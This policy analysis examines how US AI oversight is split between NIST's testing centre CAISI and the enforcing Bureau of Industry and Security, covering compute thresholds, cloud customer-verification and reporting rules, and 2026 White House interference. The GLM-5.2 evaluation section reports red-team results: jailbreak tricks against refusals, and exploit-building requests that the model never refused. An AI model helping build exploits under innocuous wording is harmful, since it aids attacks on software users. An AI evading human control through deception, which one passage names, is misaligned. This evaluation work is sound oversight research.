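# Splitting technical AI expertise and enforcement power between NIST's CAISI and an enforcing agency

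## CAISI, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the tasks they could divide

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office of the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency whose standards are mostly voluntary, and CAISI cannot make a company do anything. The department's power to compel companies lies chiefly with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and can require licenses, inspect buyers, forbid sales and fine companies that break its rules.

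American oversight of AI is therefore already split between a technical body, which measures and advises, and an enforcing agency, which can compel and punish. The split grew out of what the two agencies did before AI. In a deliberate version, the technical body would set the amounts of computing power and the test results at which legal duties begin, and the enforcing agency would check that companies comply, including the cloud providers that rent out computers to others for training AI models. Whether this is a good arrangement depends on which jobs go to which side, and on whether the technical body can do its part without political pressure on its results.

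### Training compute, model evaluation and customer verification

Developers build an AI model by training it. Software runs the model over a vast body of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, a little at each step. Every adjustment costs arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total over the whole run is the model's training compute. For large language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

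training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes roughly 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

An outsider can calculate the same number from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the running time. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At the lower rate, 30,000 of them need a little over three months to perform 10^26 FLOP. When a developer rents its computers, it knows the parameters and tokens while a separate company, the data centre's owner, knows the chips and hours, so an inspector with access to both can calculate the figure each way and compare the results.

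A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which a legal duty applies, such as reporting the training run to the government or testing the model. Compute is an appealing measure because developers can calculate it before a run starts, counting it takes little judgement, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But it is a rough proxy for capability. Two models trained with equal compute can differ a lot in what they can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. A threshold written into a regulation stays fixed until someone revises it, and the need for revision is one reason to keep specialists closely involved with the rule.

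Model evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards directly. Testers set the model tasks and score what it achieves, and they also try to talk it into helping with things it should refuse. As safeguards, a developer trains the model itself to refuse some requests and usually also runs filters around it on the developer's own servers. Legal duties can depend on test results, just as they can on compute. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, a "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

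Customer verification is a cloud provider's duty to establish who its customers are. The idea comes from banking and often keeps its banking name, know-your-customer (KYC). It matters for AI because an organisation that may not buy advanced chips can try to rent time on them instead, under its own name or somebody else's. The provider sees who opened the account, who pays, and how many chips ran for how long, but it does not normally look at what its customers compute. A government can therefore use good customer records to learn who ran a very large job and about how large it was, but only testing can show whether the resulting model can help someone attack a power station.

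### Five tasks inside the word "oversight"

Suppose a developer rents 30,000 chips and trains a model past a legal threshold. Someone had to set that threshold and define which abilities count as dangerous. Someone has to test the finished model for those abilities. Someone has to verify that the developer reported its compute accurately and that the cloud provider's customer is who it claims to be. An official then has to decide whether the model may be released and on what conditions, and an agency has to enforce that decision if the developer ignores it.

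These jobs call for different people. Measuring requires machine-learning researchers, verifying requires auditors and investigators with a right to see records, and deciding requires someone with the authority to weigh a security risk against lost business and answer for the result. The United States also divides the jobs among more than two agencies. Executive Order 14409 gave responsibility for the classified cyber benchmarks and the threshold to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to a letter from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, to two White House officials (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*).

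| Task | What it takes | Who does it in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Knowledge of how abilities arise and which ones matter | CAISI and other parts of NIST for voluntary guidelines; Treasury, NSA and CISA for the classified cyber threshold |
| Measuring | Researchers, computers, access to models | CAISI for unclassified tests; Treasury, NSA and CISA for the classified benchmarks |
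| Verifying reports | Auditors, a right to demand records and visit sites | BIS for exported goods; no federal agency as a standing duty for training runs |
| Deciding | Authority to weigh risks against costs | The Commerce Department for exports, with White House officials heavily involved |
| Enforcing | Investigators and penalties | BIS, with the Justice Department for criminal cases |

Proposals to separate technical expertise from enforcement are often vague about verification, which is difficult to assign to either side. Obtaining a cloud provider's records takes legal power, but working out from those records whether a customer trained one large model or served a thousand small ones takes technical skill. If a plan gives verification entirely to one side, that side will lack either the power or the skill it needs.

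### CAISI's origins, money and legal standing

The Biden administration created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under the president's executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's list of the institute's publications includes two joint tests of unreleased models with its British counterpart.

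In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its present name, dropping "safety" from the title. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in a statement reported by Investing News Network in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, although the standards had always been voluntary. The new task list kept the agreements with developers and the unclassified testing, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It gave more weight to foreign models and possible back doors in them. It also gave the centre the diplomatic job of guarding against what the US Department of Commerce called "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The plan for the renamed centre included cooperation with BIS from the start.

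How much changed in practice is debatable. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants Congress to write the centre into law, told a hearing in early 2026 that the body had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, according to MeriTalk. At the same hearing Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported a permanent CAISI but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he saw as NIST's strength. Obernolte, by contrast, valued the evaluations as a toolbox for the agencies that regulate particular industries, and a body that mostly writes standards would give those agencies few such tools.

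CAISI has little money for the subject it covers. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and it has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government computing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million and reports that the British equivalent has more than three times the staff and almost six times the money. The Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's, apparently because it leaves out the loan. CAISI does have a reputation for talent. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who led the work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many in Washington consider the centre's technical staff among the strongest in government.

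CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), one of its few recent publications, is a good example of its work. It evaluates a language model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone may download the parameters and run the model. CAISI downloaded the files from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without needing anyone's permission. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, to rule out a faulty set-up that would make the model look weak, and then compared the model with American ones on a range of tests.

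The cyber tests are the most informative. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Testers count how many of 16 markers the model reaches, from causing a crash up to running an attacker's own code. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 percent of the markers, compared with 38.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

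CAISI then combined the benchmark results using item response theory, a method from school exam scoring that estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same results. On that scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber skills. It was therefore roughly four to six months behind those American releases, and probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

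CAISI also caught an inflated claim by Z.ai, which had placed its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. The model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI wrote itself, whose questions could not have leaked into anyone's training data.

The model's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused the ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits but avoided openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be.

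CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 reports what the model can do but recommends no license, restriction or condition, so an official who reads it still has the whole decision to make. The scores also depend on the test set-up. CAISI's maths scores for GLM-5.2 dropped by 5 to 10 percent without a particular prompt that Z.ai supplies. Its scores on a well-known coding benchmark tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in prompts and token budgets. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model that the two bodies tested two weeks after CAISI finished with GLM-5.2, gives GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench as 24 percent, against the earlier 21.4. The settings may have differed, but a regulation with a threshold of 22 percent would have applied to the model on the later figure and not on the earlier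 one. If a legal duty depends on a test score, whoever writes the criterion also has to specify the test conditions in detail, which is a strong reason to have the same agency set the criteria and do the measurement.

Neither AI companies nor federal agencies are legally required to act on CAISI's work, as Transformer points out, and no statute lists its responsibilities. Lawmakers have drafted bills to change that. For now, companies share their models voluntarily, and whichever administration is in office decides CAISI's tasks.

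### Control from the White House in 2026

CAISI exists only by administrative decision, and its leadership changes in 2026 tested how much protection that gives a technical body. In April the Commerce Department put Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge of CAISI, but he was out four days later. White House officials had abruptly asked him to resign, and some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official who had come to Commerce from the research organisation MITRE, replaced him.

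On 5 May CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department soon deleted the page without explanation. In *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, The Next Web interpreted the deletion as a sign of disagreement within the government over how to deal with AI developers. The Journal's sources said the White House wanted the announcement taken down while it finished its executive order. Both explanations may be true, and in either case the White House or the department, not CAISI, decided what the public could read about CAISI's agreements.

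In June, the week after the president signed Executive Order 14409, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI is reportedly still testing models internally. Some officials resented the instruction because they thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

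CAISI still published some assessments after the halt, although accounts of this episode often say it fell silent. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the joint British and American assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. Both models are Chinese, but CAISI had also published mostly on Chinese models in the year before the halt, so it is hard to tell from outside how much the instruction suppressed. The assessments of Chinese models also seem to have narrowed. Khanna (2026), writing to Lutnick as the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI no longer reported whether Chinese models repeat party propaganda, which the administration had told it to study in the AI Action Plan. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on this topic.

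Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a Commerce official described Fall's appointment as interim from the outset, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. The post was still empty in November. Khanna's letter treats Fall's departure as a second White House ouster, though the evidence for that is much thinner than it is for Burns.

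By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump took to calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on the technology. The force answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

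In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials and does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics told the AP that findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons might now be softened to suit the industry. Others thought that being close to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. That is a serious argument for an office that has $10 million and whose findings nobody is obliged to act on. But the arrangement would make CAISI more influential by making it less independent, and an enforcing agency that relied on its results could no longer be sure they reflected CAISI's own judgment.

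Outsiders have little means of checking. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that early that month the administration declined to release key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them. In late November, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still gave the centre much the same tasks as in June 2025, in much the same wording, with "SI" in place of "AI". It did not mention a White House reporting line. The centre's official job has therefore barely changed through three heads, a renaming and a publication ban. The changes at the centre all came through personnel decisions and instructions, which a written mandate of this kind does not restrain.

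### What the Bureau of Industry and Security can do

BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need a license for certain destinations, buyers or uses, and a separate Entity List of organisations to which nobody may ship controlled items without a license. The State, Defense and Energy departments review exporters' license applications alongside BIS. The bureau can act more quickly by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license, without any public rule. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July 2026 that these letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process that a license does. The Commerce Department had sent one in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models.

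BIS uses end-use checks for verification. Officers visit a foreign buyer before the bureau grants a license, to establish that the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be. If BIS cannot confirm a buyer's good faith, it can put the buyer on an Unverified List, which makes further purchases harder. No other part of the American system comes as close to verifying who holds AI hardware. But the checks are much less suited to a customer who rents ten thousand chips over the internet for six weeks and then closes the account than to a buyer who installs chips in a rack. A rental leaves no shipment to follow or warehouse to visit, so the evidence is in the cloud provider's records.

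A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. In civil cases, the government need not prove intent, and the Act sets a maximum fine per violation of $300,000, which BIS adjusts for inflation, or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. For a large order of AI chips, twice the transaction's value can be billions of dollars. BIS can also bar a company from exporting altogether, which may be worse than the fine for a firm that depends on foreign sales.

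BIS has an enforcement budget of $122 million and has asked Congress for $301 million. Its current budget is about twelve times CAISI's yearly appropriation, and the requested increase alone is almost eighteen times that appropriation. Even so, S&P Global, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Members of both parties at the July hearing wondered whether the bureau needed better rules more than it needed more agents.

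BIS does not claim to have CAISI's expertise. When a member of Congress pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done its own analysis of the Anthropic models, he answered that another part of the department, CAISI, handles assessment. On paper, then, the two bodies complement each other well.

### Whether to keep them apart

The usual case for separation begins with the claim that a company will show more to a body that cannot punish it. The GLM-5.2 assessment offers some support for this. For comparison, CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that the public cannot get, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. That kind of access needs a willing developer. Budd's letter describes NIST's experts as a trusted resource for the leading laboratories, and OpenAI has lobbied the administration to preserve CAISI's power.

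A less flattering reading of OpenAI's support is that a company would naturally prefer a tester that cannot harm it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reading is right. The argument from candour is strong for model evaluation, because compelling an engineer to explain, in good faith and before release, where a model is likely to misbehave is far harder than compelling a company to hand over records. The argument is fairly weak for checking cloud customers, because an agency can legally demand a customer list, a chip count or an electricity bill, and the company's willingness matters little. A body with that power would probably learn more about cloud customers than a friendly one without it.

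Recruitment is another reason to separate expertise from enforcement. Good researchers have well-paid alternatives, and many of them would rather do science than build cases for prosecutors. CAISI's staff are evidence for this argument, but the events of 2026 are evidence against it. Publishing is a large part of what a government laboratory can offer a scientist, and the White House curtailed it in June. People have also left the centre, including a director who lasted four days. That will make candidates wary of the job whether or not CAISI can issue fines.

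Separating testing from enforcement should also protect the findings. An office that does both has reasons to overstate its findings to justify a case it has already opened, or understate them to avoid a fight it might lose. A tester with no stake in the penalty can publish what it found and leave enforcement to others. One laboratory can also serve the regulators of banks, hospitals and power companies, as Obernolte's toolbox remark suggests, so none of them needs to build its own.

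However, this protection guards only against pressure from the enforcing agency, and in 2026 the pressure came from above both agencies. CAISI and BIS answer to the same commerce secretary, who answers to the president. Separating two offices within one department does not stop the White House from removing a director or halting a publication. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to a different department, partly because Commerce exists to promote business. That would change which secretary could put pressure on the centre, but the president would have the same power over it.

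The most damaging objection to separating expertise from enforcement is that officials can ignore CAISI's findings. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them, but according to Transformer, the results had little influence on the handful of senior officials who made the decision. A bigger budget would improve CAISI's tests without requiring officials to consider the results.

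Another drawback of the split is delay. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model appeared and released it nine days later, by which time anyone could have had a copy for a month. If an enforcing agency then has to study the findings and make its own decision, the process takes months instead of weeks. The joint team was much faster with Kimi K3, releasing preliminary results a week after launch and before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights, but those results came from a small set of tests. An enforcing agency in a hurry can also avoid the delay by acting without the experts, but then the two agencies aren't actually dividing the work.

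Dividing the work also blurs responsibility. In Kessler's answer to Congress, for example, the bureau that held the legal power pointed to CAISI for the analysis, while by Transformer's account CAISI had been peripheral to the decision. Legislators had no single official to hold responsible for the evidence behind the restriction. The Associated Press offers car safety as a contrast. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data, writes the safety standards and can order recalls, so it is clearly responsible if it gets a judgement wrong. It also tests finished products that it can buy from a dealer, so it depends much less than CAISI does on the goodwill of the companies whose products it tests.

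Requiring BIS to act on CAISI's findings would keep them from being ignored, but it would undermine the appeal of separating the two roles, because every developer would treat a CAISI test as the first stage of an enforcement case and bring lawyers to it. If BIS could disregard the findings, developers would worry less, but BIS would also be under less pressure to act. A duty to respond would be a compromise. BIS would have to answer CAISI's recommendations within a set time and give its reasons, but it could still refuse them. Developers would still have reason to fear a bad result, though less than under an automatic penalty. How much less would depend on what CAISI could share with BIS, which no American law currently settles for AI models.

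## The compute thresholds and reporting rules of 2023 to 2025

President Biden made the first American attempt to base legal duties on the split between testers and enforcers. On 30 October 2023 he signed the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Executive Order 14110. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot give them new powers over companies, so Biden had to use powers that Congress had already granted for other purposes. He used the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence, to question American AI developers. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency, to cover foreign customers of American cloud providers.

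BIS proposed two regulations under the order in 2024. In January 2025 it issued another, the AI diffusion rule, as part of its export controls. None of the three is in operation today.

### Who did what under Executive Order 14110

NIST and the Department of Energy got the technical work. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, which means attacking a model as an adversary would to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. It also had to start work on benchmarks for auditing what models can do, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy separately had to develop tests for nuclear, chemical and biological threats.

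The compulsory part went to the secretary of commerce, and within the department to BIS. Within 90 days the secretary had to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, who held each model's weights (its parameters), how those weights were protected, and how the model had performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

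The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by capability. The model had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyber attacks, or evading human control through deception. It also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and a wide range of uses. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

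NIST's work and BIS's were connected only through the test results that companies had to report, and no result, however bad, would have delayed a release. The deadlines were also in the wrong order, with the reporting duty due by late January 2024 and NIST's guidance by late July. In the six months between, companies were to describe whatever tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication, so BIS could not easily have compared their answers.

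BIS could not observe a model's dangerous abilities before the model existed, so it needed another way to know whom to question. Biden ordered the secretary of commerce to define "technical conditions" for models and clusters and to update them regularly, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. The order did not include NIST in that list. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the secretary could have asked its staff for numbers at any time, and perhaps did. But NIST had no formal right to propose a threshold, and the secretary had no duty to consider one. The order is therefore only partly a case of technical experts setting criteria for an enforcing agency, because NIST wrote the test methods while the secretary controlled the thresholds.

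### The interim thresholds and their arithmetic

The order set interim thresholds that applied until the secretary defined the conditions. A developer had to report a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. A cluster was reportable if its machines were in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for AI training. The networking condition distinguishes clusters for training large models from warehouses of loosely connected servers. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results, and on a slow network they would spend much of their time waiting.

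The order contains no explanation of these numbers. In September 2024, BIS wrote that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI. The drafters probably set the threshold just above the existing frontier so that reporting would begin with the next generation of models. A cluster running at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. It is unclear whether the drafters worked this out or just liked round numbers. Nothing in the order connects 10^26 to a test result showing that danger begins there. Lawmakers have since reused the figure in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, while the European Union chose 10^25.

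The model test and the cluster test measure different things, and a simple example shows how far apart they can be. Take 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second at their peak, with training using 40 percent of that:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 145 days

The developer crosses the model threshold after about 145 days and has to report. The cluster test uses the theoretical maximum, so the running time and the 40 percent don't affect it. Together, these chips peak at 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the cluster threshold. The owner would need about 100,000 of them before it had to report the cluster.

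The gap mattered more for foreign cloud customers, because the interim test for them required both more than 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. An American developer that trained for 146 days on the 20,000 chips would have had to report the model, but if a foreign developer had rented the same chips for the same job, the cloud provider would have had nothing to report. A customer who wanted to avoid being reported could have trained more slowly on fewer chips, without needing to split the run between providers.

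| Use of the chips | Developer in the US reports the model | Owner reports the cluster | Cloud provider reports a foreign customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips, 146 days of training | Yes | No | No |
| 100,000 chips, 30 days of training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 chips that only run finished models | No | Yes | No |
| 100 chips, 30 days of training on biological sequences | Yes | No | No |

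The last row follows from the lower biological threshold, which 100 chips reach in about 29 days. The order gives no reason for that threshold either. Presumably the drafters thought a model trained on genetic data could be dangerous at a much smaller size. But the test for foreign cloud customers dealt only with malicious cyber activity and did not include the lower threshold, so a foreign laboratory could have trained such a model on an American cloud without a report.

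### The cloud customer-identification rule

The rule on cloud customers began with Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. The order was a response to hackers who rented American servers, used them to steal data or spy, and moved to other rented servers before investigators could trace them. The department asked for public comment in September 2021 and received 21 responses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security published the full proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024, with Biden's AI provisions added.

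It covered infrastructure as a service, the rental of raw processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. A provider would first have had to collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and then verify the identity of any foreign customer. The duty to verify would have extended to any foreign individual who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it.

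Providers could have chosen their own methods, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who each customer was. BIS left out national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome. Providers would have had to keep their records for two years after an account was closed or last used. Each year they would have had to certify their procedures to the department and report how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

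American providers would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers, companies abroad that rent American cloud capacity and rent it out again. Each reseller would have had to run an identification programme of the same standard. If a provider received evidence that a reseller was failing to do so, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

The AI provisions would also have required providers to tell the department within 15 days if they knew of a transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's owners, payment details and internet addresses. It would also have given the estimated number of operations in the training run, its dates and the type of chip, and covered the customer's security, including any unauthorised access to model weights in the previous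 four years.

This duty depended heavily on the word "knowledge", which BIS defined much as export law does, to include awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of facts. In one of the bureau's examples, an American company would have had to report because it invested in a foreign developer partly through cloud computing credits and had reason to believe the developer would spend them on a large model. An ordinary provider has more trouble knowing what a customer is doing, because it sees only a long job on thousands of chips, which could be training, a scientific simulation or the running of a finished model. BIS asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training a reportable model, but it did not propose that NIST should answer this technical question.

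BIS asked whether citing NIST's digital identity guidelines (Special Publication 800-63) would help providers verify customers. An enforcing agency would then have relied on an existing NIST standard, but only to establish who the customers were. The secretary of commerce was to define a reportable model later, in "interpretive rules." Agencies can usually issue such rules without public comment, so the department could have updated the threshold quickly, but with little outside scrutiny.

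The penalties came from IEEPA and were close to those for breaking export rules. The criminal maximums were the same, and the civil fines differed only in their fixed amount, which before inflation adjustments was $250,000 per violation under IEEPA and $300,000 under the export rules.

BIS's cost estimates show how uncertain it was about the rule's reach. It thought that between 25 and 1,837 firms might have to comply, and reached the higher number by counting every American telecommunications reseller. It estimated that checking one new account would cost about $39 in staff time, and that all such checks would cost between $78,000 and $71.5 million a year. It assumed that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year, which seems low for the largest cloud companies.

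Most of the public comments were hostile. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) argued that the proposed rule conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which requires a government body to get a subpoena, court order or warrant for certain customer records. The rule would have made providers routinely send such records to the Commerce Department. CDT also warned that large stores of identity data would attract attackers. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about harm to its industry and users' privacy.

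ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) accepted the goal of stopping foreign hackers but predicted that the rule would be ineffective and make American cloud companies less competitive. Some respondents in 2021 had already argued that capable attackers would get past identity checks. This objection is a good reason to doubt that the rule would stop spies, but it is weaker for a customer who needs thousands of scarce chips for months, because that customer has to move a lot of money and usually has to negotiate with a salesperson.

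Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University supported the proposal's customer identification rules as an important step, despite their limitations, but wanted BIS to delay the AI training reports until allied countries had agreed to complementary rules. Their advice makes sense for rented computing. If only American providers report, a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can rent chips from a foreign provider, and the United States loses both the business and the information.

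### The quarterly reporting rule

BIS surveyed American developers before it proposed a reporting regulation. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Biden's order, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning dual-use foundation models. On 11 September, it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would repeat the survey every quarter.

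The Defense Production Act lets the government study whether American industry can supply the country's defence. BIS therefore had to present its questions about AI safety as questions about defence supply. BIS argued that military contractors would build these models into equipment, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were, and whether a hostile actor could disable or manipulate them. This reasoning supports a demand for information much better than it supports a rule about which models a company may release, and BIS did not propose such a rule.

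The proposal would have required a company to email BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about training, the protection of weights, red-team results and other safety matters, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. All answers would have been confidential by law.

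BIS expected zero to 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at the time and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work. Unlike the cloud rule, the proposal listed no fine or prison term.

BIS also revised the cluster test. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some clusters. But it dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could no longer avoid reporting by spreading one tightly connected cluster over several buildings. BIS moved biological models to a separate survey.

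Two smaller additions specified how to count operations. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, and a chip's speed would exclude sparsity, a method of skipping zeros that lets chipmakers advertise a higher figure. But the rule did not specify the numerical precision at which to measure speed. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and developers can train with either. A company would have had to report a cluster of about 100,000 H100s using the 16-bit speed, or about 50,000 using the 8-bit speed. NIST, a measurement institute, would probably have noticed the omission.

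NIST's role shrank between Biden's order and the rule BIS proposed. The order called for the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. The proposed rule called for results from "relevant AI red-team testing" and did not mention NIST. BIS could still have asked about NIST's methods in its questionnaires, but the proposed rule did not tie the duty to report to NIST's work.

The proposal also included little verification. The Defense Production Act, on which it was based, allows the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony, but BIS proposed only emails, questions and follow-up questions. It might have checked a developer's account of a training run against a data-centre owner's account of the hardware, since both had to report. But as the 20,000-chip example shows, a developer could exceed the model threshold on a cluster that its owner did not have to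 declare, leaving BIS with only the developer's account.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to compute thresholds. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but in this rule the threshold only decided who received a questionnaire. Setting it too high would have been worse than setting it a little too low, because BIS would have missed a small but dangerous model, rather than making a few rich companies fill in forms for harmless ones. The objection is more serious for the rule BIS issued four months later, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide whether a company needed a license.

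### The diffusion rule's control on model weights

BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in the last days of the Biden administration. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 for the rest. Most of the framework concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also introduced a license requirement for the weights of the most advanced AI models. Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the developer cannot take it back or keep the safeguards in place.

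The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described two exclusions. Open-weight models were exempt because anyone could already download them. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could use a license exception to send closed weights to most destinations, but not to countries under an arms embargo. BIS added security conditions for storing the weights of the most advanced American models abroad.

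Under the exemption for weaker closed models, each release of a stronger open-weight model would have freed more closed models from the control without an amendment. If BIS had used capability to decide which closed models were weaker, it would have needed comparisons like CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, which put that open-weight model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Closed models below that level would then have needed no license. Of all the American rules in this period, this one had the most natural role for a technical body in deciding whom a legal duty covered.

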